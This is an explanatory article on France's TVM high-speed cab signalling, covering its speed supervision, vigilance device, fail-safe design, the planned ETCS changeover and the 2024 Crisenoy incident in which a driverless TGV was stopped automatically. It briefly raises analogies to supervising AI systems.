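# Cab signalling that overrides an unresponsive driver: the French TVM system as a precedent for automatic intervention in fast machines and in AI

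## Why can a driver at 300 km/h not rely on lineside signals?

Transmission Voie-Machine (TVM, "track-to-train transmission") is the signalling system that France developed for its high-speed railway lines. A display on the driver's desk replaces coloured lights beside the track. It shows speed limits in kilometres per hour, which trackside equipment sends through the rails to an antenna under the train. The driver controls the train, but an on-board computer applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds the permitted speed by more than a small margin.

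The French signalling company CSEE developed TVM in the 1970s for the TGV (*train à grande vitesse*, "high-speed train"), a project of the national railway, SNCF. The first line to use it, from Paris to Lyon, opened in 1981. The line now carries 240 trains a day and a third of all French high-speed traffic, according to *The Paris–Lyon LGV+ line* by SNCF Réseau, the SNCF company that runs the network. SNCF Réseau is replacing TVM on this line with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the common standard that is taking over from national systems. The ERTMS Users Group's *SNCF Réseau, France* gives September 2026 as the planned commissioning date.

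A fairly simple machine has supervised people doing a fast and dangerous job for more than four decades. What does its success imply for supervising other fast machines, such as aircraft and cars, which receive no limits from a track? Do any of its lessons apply to AI systems, whose failures no fixed sensor reports?

### Blocks and track circuits

Trains cannot swerve and take a long time to stop, so railways keep them apart by dividing the line into blocks, fixed lengths of track that normally hold one train each. TrainWeb's *The TGV Signaling System*, a technical guide from 1998, gives the nominal block length as 2,100 m on the Paris–Lyon line and 1,500 m on lines with TVM 430, the later version of the system.

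On a conventional line, lights on posts show the driver the state of the blocks ahead. Green means the next block is clear, and red means stop. SNCF's *How does rail signalling work?* explains that amber means the next signal could be red, so the driver must slow down enough to be able to stop there. Drivers need this warning because a train at line speed usually cannot stop within the distance at which they can see a red light.

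TVM lines detect trains with track circuits. A transmitter feeds an alternating current into the rails at one end of a block, and a receiver picks it up at the other. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit. The receiver loses the signal, and the signalling system treats the block as occupied. The same current also carries the speed code to the train.

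### How far a train runs before it stops

The distance a train needs in order to stop is, to a good approximation,

d = vτ + v²/2b

where v is the speed, τ the reaction time and b the deceleration. The first term is the ground the train covers at full speed before the brakes take hold. The second is the braking itself: a train that slows at a steady rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and the product of the two is v²/2b.

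At 300 km/h a train covers 83.3 m every second. With a reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it travels 250 m before braking and 3,472 m while braking, about 3.7 km in all. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, the same train at 150 km/h would need about 1 km to stop.

Real trains need close to the 3.7 km in the worked example. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Relevant Observations on the TGV High Speed Train* (1991), written after a delegation visited France, gives an emergency stopping distance from 300 km/h of 3,500 m in normal conditions and 4,500 m with a full load, slippery rails and two of the train's brake units out of action. The European Union's current rules for rolling stock (2023) cap the distance at 3,650 m for a normally loaded high-speed train on level track. That distance includes the time the brakes take to build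 up force, which must be less than 3 seconds, but not the driver's reaction time. The 3 seconds in the worked example therefore cannot cover both slow brakes and a slow driver, so 3.7 km is, if anything, a little short.

Stronger brakes would not help much, because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. For speeds up to 250 km/h, the European Union generally forbids designers to assume a wheel–rail adhesion coefficient above 0.15, and the limit falls at higher speeds, to 0.125 at 300 km/h. Multiplying 0.125 by the acceleration of gravity gives a maximum deceleration of about 1.2 m/s² for any brake that works through the wheels.

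Signal engineers also have to plan for stops that are worse than typical. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) calculates the stopping distance for a high-speed train at 300 km/h on a slight downhill slope with wet rails. It allows only a one-in-a-billion chance that the brakes will perform worse on dry rails than the computer assumes, then makes a further deduction for wet rails. Together, these corrections reduce the assumed braking power to less than three-quarters of its nominal value. The resulting distance is 7,513 m, including 1,083 m for the driver to respond. The Federal Railroad Administration found that French signals in 1991 allowed even more distance, 8 to 10 km for a stop from 300 km/h, so that drivers could brake gently in normal running.

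### What the driver would see

If a lineside signal comes into view 500 m ahead, a driver at 300 km/h reaches it in 6 seconds. If the signal is red and the driver takes 3 seconds to react, the train passes it at about 289 km/h and stops about 3.2 km beyond it.

Lineside signals can work even when a train cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. A driver who had to stop within the 500 m in view could go no faster than about 104 km/h, but ordinary trains exceed that speed every day under coloured lights because amber signals give drivers advance warning. In principle, a high-speed line could do the same with a series of caution signals spread over 8 or 10 km.

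A driver at 300 km/h could see lineside signals but could not be relied on to read them all. With a signal every 2,000 m, a new one would arrive every 24 seconds and, if visible from 500 m, stay in view for 6. There would be around 200 between Paris and Lyon. In fog that cut visibility to 200 m, each would be in view for 2.4 seconds, and a driver who missed one would have used up 2 km of braking distance before the next appeared. According to TrainWeb, a driver cannot read such signals *reliably*, and nobody can expect the necessary vigilance of a human being for long periods or in bad weather. SNCF overstates the problem when it tells the public that trackside lights are not visible from a TGV at over 300 km/h, since a light 500 m away is visible at any speed.

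Under SNCF Réseau's *Dispositions complémentaires à l'annexe VII de l'arrêté du 19 mars 2012* (2025), the operating rules for TVM, drivers above 220 km/h follow the display in the cab instead of signals on the ground. In 1991 the Federal Railroad Administration had already reported SNCF's finding that 220 km/h was the highest speed at which a driver could perceive wayside signals. But the time available to read a signal falls gradually as speed rises. A driver 500 m from a signal reaches it in 8.2 seconds at 220 km/h and 6 seconds at 300. Germany required continuous train control above 160 km/h, while Spain, like France, chose 220. The threshold seems to reflect a judgement about how many misread signals a railway can tolerate more than a fixed limit of human eyesight.

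### Moving the signal into the cab

Cab signalling displays the signal on the driver's desk. American railways had installed it in the 1920s, decades before the TGV arrived. Some versions update the display only at certain points along the line, so the driver may see outdated information between them. TVM sends speed limits continuously, keeps each limit in view for as long as it applies, and sounds a horn when it changes. A driver who looks away for ten seconds at 300 km/h could miss a lineside signal altogether, but can still read the limit on the desk afterwards. SNCF Réseau nevertheless instructs drivers to check the display frequently, whether or not the horn has sounded.

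Blue boards with a yellow triangle mark the ends of the blocks along the track. According to TrainWeb, a driver at full speed does not need to see them. When the cab display shows a stop instruction, the driver must halt at the first board that requires it. By then the train is moving slowly enough for the driver to find the board.

ETCS goes a step further, with a computer that calculates a braking point for each train. With lineside signals, as the European Railway Agency points out, braking begins at a fixed place, so a train with weak brakes has to run more slowly along the whole line. Under ETCS, that train can keep to the line speed and start slowing down earlier.

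### Warning and override

A cab display solves the problem of signals the driver cannot see, but it does not help if the driver sees the display and fails to act, or has fallen ill. The number on the desk and the horn are both warnings, which inform the driver but leave the decision to them. An override is an automatic action that replaces the controller's own. On a train, this means braking without the driver's input or against it.

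ETCS warns the driver before it intervenes. In the European Railway Agency's high-speed example, the display invites the driver to brake 9 seconds before the train would exceed the permitted speed. If the driver has not braked by then, a more insistent visual and audible warning follows for another 4 seconds. After that, in the agency's words, ETCS will "bypass the human in charge".

The agency calls this last layer a parachute. Some older systems brake only when a train passes a signal at danger, and the agency counts those, at most, as parachutes that open too close to the ground. At 300 km/h, a train that began braking at the red signal would still run about 3.5 km past it, so an override at that speed has to act on a prediction, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

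TVM uses speed supervision, known by its French abbreviation COVIT, to compare the train's actual speed with the permitted one. The Federal Railroad Administration found that once COVIT has triggered an emergency stop, the driver cannot cancel the braking until the train is standing still.

*Alertness and speed control systems and automatic pilots (including KVB and TVM)*, an entry in the French engineering encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur, dates the first devices for checking that a driver is attentive to the 19th century, and adds that another hundred years passed before speed control made automatic protection truly effective. The delay was probably due in part to the information each device needs. A pedal and a timer are enough to check that someone is awake. To judge whether a train is going too fast, the onboard equipment needs the permitted speed for that stretch of track at that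 moment, which has to come from outside the train.

The designers kept a human driver even though the onboard computer had enough information to drive the train. According to TrainWeb, they did so because the system adapts poorly to unforeseen situations.

### Failing towards a stop

An override can also break. Railway engineers therefore design signalling to be fail-safe, which means that a fault leads to the safe state. For a train, that state is a stop.

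The track circuit is the textbook case of fail-safe design. A clear block lets the current through to the receiver and an occupied block does not, so a dead transmitter or a cut cable has the same effect as a train. A system in which each train closed a switch to send an alarm would be just as easy to build and would work equally well on most days, but a cut cable would look like an empty track.

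Sensors in the cab report to the signalling computer which indication the display is actually showing, and the train stops if the display fails. If the display goes blank, SNCF Réseau requires the driver to try at once to switch the cab signalling on by hand, and to make an emergency stop if no indication appears. If the display shows an indication that the driver cannot read, the driver must stop immediately and contact the traffic controller.

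Some of these stops delay trains unnecessarily, because the track ahead was clear and only a cable had failed. The principle also covers only the faults that engineers have managed to make the system treat as danger. Occasionally a fault has the opposite effect, and the system reports a clear block when a train is standing in it. Engineers call this a wrong-side failure. The driver sees an ordinary number on the desk and has no trackside signal to compare it with.

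## How does a slowing train make the trains behind it slow down?

TVM's track circuits detect only whether a block is occupied, so they give the same reading for a train at 300 km/h as for one standing still. A braking train sends no warning back along the line.

A slow train affects the trains behind it because it takes longer to leave each block. Two coupled TGV sets are about 400 m long, so they travel 1,900 m from when the nose enters a 1,500 m block to when the tail leaves it. That takes 23 seconds at 300 km/h and 40 seconds at 170 km/h. For the extra 17 seconds, the trackside equipment keeps transmitting low-speed codes in the blocks behind. A following train that reaches those blocks in that time has to slow down, but one further back never receives the low-speed codes.

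### From the rails to the driver's desk

Each track circuit has its transmitter at the exit end of the block and its receiver at the entry end. When a train enters, its first axle shorts the circuit, and the block registers as occupied. This depends on good contact between the wheels and the rails, which has sometimes failed.

Current carrying the speed code still flows between the transmitter and the first axle. Antennas under the nose of the train pick it up by induction. They must hang ahead of the first axle because the axle diverts the current and leaves little signal in the rails behind it. *Système de signalisation de classe B* (2016), the on-board equipment specification from the French rail safety authority (EPSF), requires at least 1.20 m between the antennas and the axle and recommends 2 m. TrainWeb gives about 1 m.

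To keep neighbouring circuits from interfering with each other, TVM 430 uses four carrier frequencies. Blocks on one track alternate between 1,700 and 2,300 Hz, and blocks on the other between 2,000 and 2,600 Hz. Electrical joints between blocks confine each signal to its own block but let the 50 Hz current that powers the trains return through the rails.

Trackside boxes choose the codes, and each box controls about ten blocks, or 15 km of line. The box transmits a stop code in the block directly behind an occupied one, and codes for progressively higher speeds in the blocks further back, up to full line speed. This sequence often runs from one box's area into the next, so neighbouring boxes have to tell each other which blocks are occupied.

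On the train, two processors filter and decode the signal in parallel. The display then shows black figures on green for full line speed, white figures on black for a lower speed, and 000 on red for a stop. EPSF distinguishes three kinds of indication: a speed limit for normal running, a warning and an execution. A warning gives the speed the train must reach by the end of the block, while an execution gives a speed it must not exceed from now on. So 230 can mean either "slow to 230 by the next board" or "stay below 230 now".

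### What the rails transmit

TVM 300, the original version, superimposes one of 18 audio frequencies on the carrier at a time, so it can send at most 18 different messages. TVM 430 has 27 audio frequencies and can send any combination of them. Each frequency stands for one binary digit, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the train receives a 27-bit word with about 134 million possible values.

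On the line from Paris to the Channel Tunnel, the first to use TVM 430, the word has five fields:

- **Speed (8 bits).** This field gives the maximum safe speed in the block, the target speed at its end and the target speed at the end of the next block. On a 300 km/h line, each can be 300, 270, 230, 170 or 0.
- **Block length (6 bits).** Blocks in the terminal areas of the Channel Tunnel are only about a tenth as long as those on the open line.
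- **Gradient (4 bits).** This is an average over the block. A train needs more room to stop when it is running downhill.
- **Network (3 bits).** The network code determines how the on-board computer interprets the speed field. Eurostar trains need it because they run both on 300 km/h lines and in the tunnel, where the limit is 160 km/h.
- **Error check (6 bits).** The trackside equipment calculates these bits from the other 21, and the train repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the train has misread the word.

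The check is a cyclic redundancy check, which lets the on-board equipment detect errors and sometimes correct them. It has only six bits, so it misses some errors, and a completely random word would pass one time in 64. But the rails transmit the word continuously, so the equipment can reread it many times.

TVM 430 uses loops of cable between the rails to send instructions that apply at a single point. A loop can, for example, switch on the cab signalling at the start of a high-speed line or instruct the train to lower its pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead wire. According to TrainWeb, a train can read the 28 bits from a loop at up to 400 km/h.

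### Train A stops and train B follows

Suppose train B follows train A on a level line with TVM 430, both at 300 km/h and three minutes apart. At that speed, three minutes is 15 km, or ten blocks. Train A then makes an emergency stop. If the blocks are numbered from B's position at that moment, B is entering block 1 and A is entering block 11.

A stops in 3,500 m, the distance the Federal Railroad Administration gave for normal conditions. This takes 84 seconds and leaves the whole train inside block 13. In that time B covers 7 km at full speed, and its display still shows 300. The gap shrinks by 3.5 km, from 15 km to 11.5 km. This reduction equals A's braking distance because a train at constant speed covers twice as much ground as one that brakes evenly from the same speed to a stop in the same time.

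Block 13 remains occupied, so the trackside equipment keeps transmitting a target of 0 in block 12, 170 in block 11, 230 in block 10 and 270 in block 9. B's driver sees the first warning when the train enters block 8, which is 126 seconds after A began to brake and 42 seconds after A stopped. The display still shows 300, but it flashes because the next block has a lower target.

| Block | Target at the end of the block | B's speed on entry | Average deceleration needed | Time in the block |
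|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 km/h, flashing | 300 km/h | none | 18 s |
| 9 | 270 km/h | 300 km/h | 0.44 m/s² | 19 s |
| 10 | 230 km/h | 270 km/h | 0.51 m/s² | 22 s |
| 11 | 170 km/h | 230 km/h | 0.62 m/s² | 27 s |
| 12 | 0 | 170 km/h | 0.74 m/s² | 64 s |

The deceleration in each block is the difference between the squares of the entry and exit speeds, divided by twice the length of the block. It rises as the train slows, which is appropriate because the wheels grip less well at high speed. Even in block 12 it stays well below the roughly 1 m/s² of A's emergency stop. B stops at the board in front of block 13 about four and a half minutes after A began to brake.

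TrainWeb describes braking as taking "nominally four" blocks but lists five for TVM 430 at 300 km/h. The example suggests that the fifth block is for the warning, since B slows down in four. The example leaves no spare block between the trains, so B would stop only about 100 m behind A. If a line keeps one block empty as a margin, every code starts 1,500 m further back.

B can sometimes move before A leaves. TVM is permissive, which means that after stopping, a driver may usually continue at low speed while watching the track ahead. The limit is usually 30 km/h. With a reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train at that speed stops in about 60 m, so the driver can rely on sight to stop in time, which is not possible at 300 km/h. However, a driver needs authorisation from the signalling centre to pass a board marked Nf, and EPSF specifies that the driver must press a button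 before passing it.

If A had slowed only to 170 km/h, B's driver might not have noticed. B's display stays at 300 as long as B is outside the five blocks of the braking sequence, which cover 7,500 m. A can take up as much as another 1,900 m, when its tail is about to leave a block, so B needs a gap of at most 9.4 km. It starts with 15 km. B gains on A at 130 km/h, so it would take about two and a half minutes to close the spare 5.6 km. If A were back at full speed before then, B's driver would see no change.

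### When a code can change inside a block

In ordinary traffic, a block's code becomes less restrictive as the train ahead moves away, and the train behind meets a more restrictive code only when it enters the next block. TVM updates the display in a similar way. According to TrainWeb, the system can lift a restriction at any point in a block but, except in an emergency, imposes a new one only at a boundary.

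If A set off again while B was in block 10, the target on B's display could rise as soon as A's tail had left block 13. B's driver could then ease off the brakes without waiting for the next board.

A code that drops in the middle of a block indicates a cause other than ordinary traffic, such as a broken rail interrupting a circuit ahead or somebody closing the line. The train may then no longer have the full braking sequence in front of it, and the driver has to brake harder than the table requires.

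### Steps and curves

Under TVM 300, the target speed changes only at block boundaries, so a graph of it looks like a staircase, while a real train slows down smoothly. TVM 430 also sends the train the length and gradient of the block, from which the on-board computer can calculate a target speed for every point in the block.

On level track with steady braking, the target speed v at a distance x into a block of length L is

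v = √(v₁² − (v₁² − v₂²)x/L)

where v₁ is the speed at the start of the block and v₂ the target at its end. Halfway through block 12, where B must slow from 170 km/h to 0, the formula gives 120 km/h. The actual curve in TVM 430 need not follow this formula exactly, but the principle is the same.

The difference matters most when a driver brakes late. Under a stepped limit, a train still doing 170 km/h halfway through block 12 would not be speeding. To stop in the remaining 750 m, it would need to decelerate at 1.49 m/s², slightly more than European rules let designers assume the wheels' grip can provide at that speed. With a continuous curve, the computer can detect the excess speed much earlier. A stepped system needs extra distance to allow for the same mistake, and TVM 300 does use longer blocks and longer braking sequences.

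To apply the curve, the computer must work out from the train's speed how far it has travelled into the block. EPSF requires three independent electrical speed signals for TVM 430. Each has a frequency of 80 Hz when the train is stationary and rises by 10 Hz for every km/h, reaching 3,080 Hz at 300 km/h. The signal probably starts at 80 Hz for safety, so that a dead sensor can't be mistaken for a stationary train.

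Trains equipped only for TVM 300 are confined to TVM 300 lines. Dual-standard equipment, which TGVs first carried in 2007, can read both versions of TVM and, in some configurations, ETCS.

### How closely trains can follow each other

Headway is the time between one train and the next. According to TrainWeb, the minimum headways in the 1990s were 5 minutes on the Paris–Lyon line, 4 minutes on the Atlantique line towards western France and 3 minutes on the Nord line towards the Channel Tunnel. The shortest headway at which the second driver would always see full line speed is the combined length of the braking sequence, one occupied block and a 400 m train, divided by the speed.

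| Line | System and speed | Block length | Braking sequence | Calculated headway | Headway in TrainWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–Lyon | TVM 300, 270 km/h | 2,100 m | 8,400 m | 2 min 25 s | 5 min |
| Atlantique | TVM 300, 300 km/h | 2,000 m | 10,000 m | 2 min 29 s | 4 min |
| Nord | TVM 430, 300 km/h | 1,500 m | 7,500 m | 1 min 53 s | 3 min |

The quoted headways are all much longer than the calculated ones. Some of the difference is presumably a margin that keeps a small delay to one train from immediately slowing the next. Shorter blocks and a shorter braking sequence account for 36 seconds of the one-minute reduction in headway from the Atlantique line to the Nord line.

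The braking sequence does not explain why trains from Paris to Lyon had to run 5 minutes apart, since the calculated headway there is almost the same as on the Atlantique line. Something else probably set the limit, such as junctions, stations or the power supply, and that could affect what a new signalling system can achieve on that line.

### Sending the authority by radio

ETCS Level 2 sends the message by radio instead of through the rails. A computer called a radio block centre gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a particular point. SNCF Réseau's *ETCS System Compatibility Tests (ESC) pour la ligne LGV+ Paris-Lyon* (2026) includes a test scenario in which the centre grants a train authority over several free blocks.

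Trains report their positions to the centre by radio, but under Level 2 the centre normally relies on track equipment to establish which blocks are free. This equipment is usually a track circuit or an axle counter, which compares the number of axles entering a block with the number leaving. A slow train therefore delays the trains behind it just as it does under TVM, by occupying its block for longer.

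Under ETCS, B in the example would receive an authority ending at the start of block 13, without the intermediate targets of 270, 230 and 170, and its own computer would calculate the braking point. B might then be able to stay at 300 km/h for longer than under TVM, depending on how cautious that calculation is. The European Railway Agency calculated a stopping distance on wet rails almost equal to the length of five TVM 430 blocks. The potential gain from ETCS is greater when compared with TVM 300, which has longer sequences.

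Some railways go further and use trains' position reports to divide each physical block into several virtual ones. The ERTMS Users Group lists a "hybrid" form of Level 2 for the line from Marseille to Ventimiglia. SNCF Réseau's intentions for Paris–Lyon are less clear. In June 2024 it removed the words "hybrid Level 3" from the cover of its test document, but one test still includes a beacon that lists Level 3 alongside Level 2 and TVM.

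By the end of 2017, France was already using Level 2 at 320 km/h on the high-speed lines from Paris to Strasbourg, Tours to Bordeaux and Le Mans to Rennes. On Paris–Lyon, SNCF Réseau is installing ETCS on top of the existing TVM 300 and TVM 430. The track circuits will have to stay as long as any trains use TVM, and they presumably supply the radio centre's information about occupied blocks.

Preparation for the change took years. SYSTRA (2024), the engineering company that managed the design of the line's 58 new technical buildings, describes a 101-hour operation over the long weekend of 11 November 2024 to bring computerised signal boxes into use. The operation was meant to allow the move to ETCS Level 2 by 2026.

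That move was planned for September 2026. The date has passed, but it is uncertain whether the move has happened, because neither the ERTMS Users Group nor SNCF Réseau announces an opening on its project page.

SNCF Réseau aims to run 16 trains an hour in each direction at peak times by 2030, up from 13. It calls this a 25% increase, but the figure is actually 23%. The average interval between trains would fall from 4 minutes 37 seconds to 3 minutes 45 seconds. Not all of the gain would come from ETCS, because the same project also strengthens the power supply and alters the stations in Paris and Lyon to accommodate more trains.

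TVM 430 could in theory support such traffic too, since the 3-minute headway that TrainWeb gives for the Nord line would allow 20 trains an hour. SNCF Réseau also wants to spare train operators the significant cost of fitting a system specific to France, and the European Union is contributing €120 million towards a common standard. Another reason to replace TVM 300 is its age. EPSF noted in 2016 that the system's on-board equipment was already out of production.

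## What happens when the driver does not react?

In the example of trains A and B, B's driver slowed over four blocks and stopped short of A. If the driver had done nothing, either of two separate devices could have stopped the train. Speed supervision (COVIT) applies the emergency brake when the train is going too fast. The vigilance device (VACMA, for *veille automatique à contrôle de maintien d'appui*) applies it when the driver stops responding at the controls.

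Neither device can replace the other. If a driver falls asleep at 300 km/h under a 300 code, COVIT does not react because the train is not speeding. A driver who is awake but misreads the display keeps working the vigilance control as usual, and VACMA does not react because it receives no speed limits.

### How far over the limit a train can go

COVIT allows a margin above the permitted speed before it brakes the train. The threshold usually quoted for a 300 km/h code is 315 km/h, a tolerance of 5%. Published figures for the lower codes disagree. EPSF's *Dispositifs de sécurité et automatismes embarqués* (2014), a set of operating rules, defines the threshold as a speed that the train cannot maintain without danger.

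The system has to tolerate some overspeed because speed sensors have errors and a train can gain a few kilometres per hour on a downhill stretch before the driver corrects it. If the emergency brake came on at 301 km/h, it would stop many trains unnecessarily. But this tolerance lengthens the stopping distance. A train needs 10% more distance to stop from 315 km/h than from 300, or about 360 m more at a deceleration of 1 m/s², and the braking sequence has to allow for that.

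A speed limit is also rarely the exact point where danger begins. *Speed Restrictions, Maximum Safe Speed and ATP Speed Supervision* (2019), a paper for signalling engineers, points out that many limits on British main lines survive through "grandfather rights", and that modern engineers would struggle to justify the precise figures. The absence of incidents suggests that those limits are not too high, but engineers cannot infer from it how much faster a train could safely go, so they must calculate any tolerance separately.

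Suppose that in the example the tolerance is 15 km/h at every speed, the limit falls smoothly along each block, and B's driver ignores the display. B enters block 9 at 300 km/h, with a target of 270 km/h at the end. After 770 m the limit has dropped to 285 km/h, and COVIT applies the emergency brake. By then the driver has had 27 seconds to react since the display began to flash, the last 9 of them in block 9.

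With the normal stopping distance of 3,500 m, B stops about 1.7 km before the block that A occupies. With the 4,500 m that a TGV may need in poor conditions, it stops about 700 m before that block.

### What the driver can undo

The Federal Railroad Administration found in 1991 that every COVIT stop ran to a standstill, but EPSF's 2014 rules distinguish between causes:

| What triggered COVIT | When the driver can restore normal running |
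|---|---|
| The train exceeded the displayed limit | Once its speed is back below the limit |
| The train was braking too slowly towards a lower limit | Once its speed is back below the limit |
| The train was braking too slowly towards a board marked Nf, with 000 on the display | Only after it has stopped |
| The train passed an Nf board without permission | Only after it has stopped and the driver has pressed a button |

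The first two rows cover a mistake that ends once the train has slowed down. An Nf board, however, protects a particular point on the line, such as a junction, and a train that is back at a moderate speed may still be heading for it.

EPSF's *Exploitation d'un train* (2026), the guide that replaced the 2014 rules in February, keeps the rule for excess speed. The driver must first be certain that speed was the cause, because COVIT can also intervene after a fault on the train or the track, and the equipment cannot always distinguish these cases. If the driver is unconscious, nobody restores normal running and the train continues to a stop.

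A driver who has permission to pass an Nf board can suspend the check for 100 m and less than 60 seconds by pressing the same button while the train is stopped. The check then resumes automatically.

### A relay that brakes when it loses power

COVIT acts on the brakes through a relay called Q-SIG, a switch that an electromagnet holds in position. While current flows through the relay's coil, its contact keeps the emergency brake off. When the current stops, the contact opens and the train brakes.

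The computer therefore has to keep supplying a current that prevents braking, rather than send a command to brake. The train brakes whenever that current stops, whether because the train is speeding, a wire has broken or the power supply has failed. The last link between the computer and the brakes thus follows the same fail-safe principle as the track circuit.

EPSF specifies that once TVM has power, closing the train's main circuit breakers energises the Q-SIG relay. The relay then holds itself in through its own contact, even if the breakers later open. If the relay drops out, that contact opens and disconnects the coil, so the relay should stay out even when the current returns. The return of power after a brief loss therefore cannot release the brake, because someone has to close the breakers again first.

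The simplicity of relays is an advantage for this purpose because an engineer can list the ways they fail, although TrainWeb calls them somewhat antiquated for such an advanced signalling system. The dangerous failure is for the contacts to weld together and stay closed when the current stops. EPSF requires contacts that open abruptly, which limits the arcing that causes welding.

When COVIT intervenes, a lamp marked "SOS CAB" lights up on the desk. A switch can bypass Q-SIG if the equipment breaks down.

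### Checking that the cab signalling is on

COVIT can enforce limits only if TVM is receiving them. On conventional lines, French trains use a different speed control, KVB, which reads beacons between the rails. At the start of a high-speed line, the train deactivates KVB and TVM takes over. If TVM failed to switch on, or switched off along the way, the train could run at high speed with neither system supervising it.

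Arming control guards against this. "Arming" TVM means putting it into service, which normally happens automatically as the train enters the line. The driver can also arm it by hand, with one button for each of the two tracks.

The check uses two more relays. A beacon at the start of the high-speed line moves the relay Q-BAL to its "high-speed line" position, where it stays until a beacon at the end moves it back. The contact of the other relay, Q-LN, stays closed as long as TVM is armed. If Q-BAL is in the high-speed position while the contact of Q-LN is open, Q-SIG loses its current and the train makes an emergency stop. No other combination of the two triggers the brake, so a train on a conventional line can run normally with TVM off.

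According to EPSF's current guide, the equipment checks that TVM is armed at the entrance to the line and again at regular intervals. The brakes also stop the train if TVM stays armed after the train has left the line, because it no longer receives any codes and the display shows three red indications.

EPSF nevertheless found that TVM can be left disarmed when a driver has to reset the train's systems after an incident on the line. The train could then set off without cab signalling and catch up with the one ahead. A supplement called KARM addresses this with an on-board GPS receiver. When the receiver locates the train on a line with TVM, and certain other conditions are met, KARM closes a contact wired in parallel with the one the beacon system uses.

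Because the two sources are wired in parallel, either is enough. If the GPS receiver fails, the beacon check still works. If KARM wrongly places an unarmed train on a high-speed line, the likely result is an unnecessary stop. Arming control only has to establish which line a train is on, so it does not matter that GPS would be poor at telling neighbouring tracks apart.

EPSF allows an operator to adopt a rule for restarting after an incident instead of using KARM, provided that the operator addresses the risk in its safety file. That option again relies on the memory of a driver whose train has just broken down.

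### Signs of life

A simple dead man's control brakes the train when the driver lets go. It fails if the driver collapses onto it or someone wedges it down. VACMA therefore requires the driver to hold a control and to release it from time to time. The control may be a pedal, a ring, a button or a touch-sensitive surface.

EPSF's *Dispositif de contrôle de l’état de veille du conducteur* (2013) sets the timings for the device that monitors driver alertness. The device turns on at 3 km/h. If the driver holds the control continuously for 55 seconds, a sound reminds them to release it. If they don't release it within another 5 seconds, the device cuts the traction power and applies the emergency brake. If the driver lets go for 2.5 seconds, a different sound comes on, and the device cuts the power and brakes after another 2.5 seconds without a response. Every interval may vary by up to 15%.

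| Driver's action | Time to braking | Distance covered at 300 km/h | Total with a 3,500 m stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets go of the control | 5 s | 0.4 km | 3.9 km |
| Keeps holding it | 60 s | 5 km | 8.5 km |

If a driver collapses onto the pedal just after renewing it, the train therefore keeps running for a full minute, or 69 seconds if the timer is at the slow end of its range. COVIT still works during that minute and, in the example, would brake train B less than half a minute after the first warning.

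Designers could shorten the one-minute holding limit, and on some French vehicles it is 30 seconds. But the driver would then have to respond twice as often, with another chance to make a mistake each time. EPSF tells designers to build vigilance contacts into controls that drivers already use, including the traction and brake handles and the horn, so that ordinary driving resets the timer.

False alarms are also a problem. Some touch-sensitive controls react to a very light touch, and the resulting short pulses have caused faults and unjustified emergency stops. The *Guide fonction de Veille* (2017), from GART, an association of French transport authorities, devotes a chapter to passengers who fall when a vigilance device brakes. It recommends preventing unwanted activations and braking more gently. High-speed trains have less scope for gentle braking, though most of their passengers are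 seated.

EPSF lists two errors by the device among its feared events: detecting an active driver who is not there, and stopping the train without cause. Its target for each is a probability below one in a million per hour of operation.

VACMA detects movement at the controls, which can show that somebody is there and able to respond, but not that they have read the display. A driver can release a pedal once a minute out of habit while thinking about something else, and a drowsy driver may still manage it when the warning sounds.

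Within 30 seconds of the train stopping, VACMA triggers a radio alarm to the traffic control centre. The driver can cancel the transmission during that time, so a driver who was merely slow to release the pedal does not have to set off an emergency response. If nobody cancels it, the controllers know that a train is standing on the line and that its driver may be ill.

### Crisenoy, 24 December 2024

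At 19:00 on Christmas Eve 2024, TGV 6689 left Paris for Lyon and Saint-Étienne with 393 passengers and four other members of staff on board. About 21 minutes later, near Crisenoy, south-east of Paris, it was running at 255 km/h with nobody at the controls. VACMA applied the emergency brake, and the train stopped at 19:22:38 after 2,320 m, according to *Chute sur la voie du conducteur d’un TGV en marche*, the first account by BEA-TT, France's land transport accident investigator. The driver had died in a fall from the train. BEA-TT's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes the death as a suicide.

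The speed and the distance give the average deceleration:

b = v²/2d = 70.8² / (2 × 2,320) ≈ 1.08 m/s²

At that rate the stop took about 65 seconds. From 300 km/h the train would have needed 3.2 km, slightly less than the normal 3.5 km. The brakes performed as their designers expected.

COVIT would not have acted as long as the train stayed below its permitted speed. It would probably have intervened eventually, when the train reached a restriction or came too close to the one in front, but on a clear line that could have taken a long time. VACMA needed at most a few seconds to act after the driver let go.

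As soon as the train stopped, the alarm went to the control centre in Lyon, which supervises the line. The warning light on the leading power car also came on. Controllers radioed the driver and, when nobody answered, allowed a member of the on-board staff to go to the cab, who found it empty. SNCF sent two drivers to take over the train. It set off again at 00:10, after the police officer in charge had given permission, and reached its destination at 03:03.

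SNCF said that neither the passengers nor other traffic had ever been in danger, because the control centre had received an automatic alert immediately. Espansione TV's *Francia macchinista si getta da treno in corsa caos linea tgv* (2024) reported the statement, along with similar reassurance from the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot. The conclusion seems right, but the alert does not explain it, because it came after the train had stopped. The vigilance device had already protected the passengers, and the track circuits kept stop codes in the block behind the stationary train whether or not anyone in Lyon was watching. The alert mattered for what people had to do next.

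The automatic stop took about a minute, but the train then stood on the line for 4 hours and 47 minutes. Part of that time was spent waiting for the police, which faster railway procedures would not have avoided. Around ten other TGVs were late, some by as much as five hours.

The final report, dated December 2025, made six recommendations, according to BEA-TT's *Bilan 2025*. SNCF's reply (2026) lists them, and none calls for a change to VACMA or TVM. They cover drivers' medical examinations, contact between drivers and staff at the start of each shift, the training of on-board staff, the documents those staff use, the handling of the crisis and the quality of later inquiries. BEA-TT had already asked for urgent checks that drivers' medical examinations were up to date, and SNCF Voyageurs replied in April 2025 (*Réponse aux recommandations immédiates*, 2025).

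One recommendation is that the national operations centre give a safety incident in progress priority for resources, even if it might need them for something else. In reply to another, SNCF reported about 9,000 assessments of on-board staff at three TGV depots in 2025, more than half of them on rare situations and emergencies. About 90% were at least acceptable, a respectable result for procedures that a member of staff may use once in a career, but about one in ten led to corrective action.

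### Warnings that a driver can cancel

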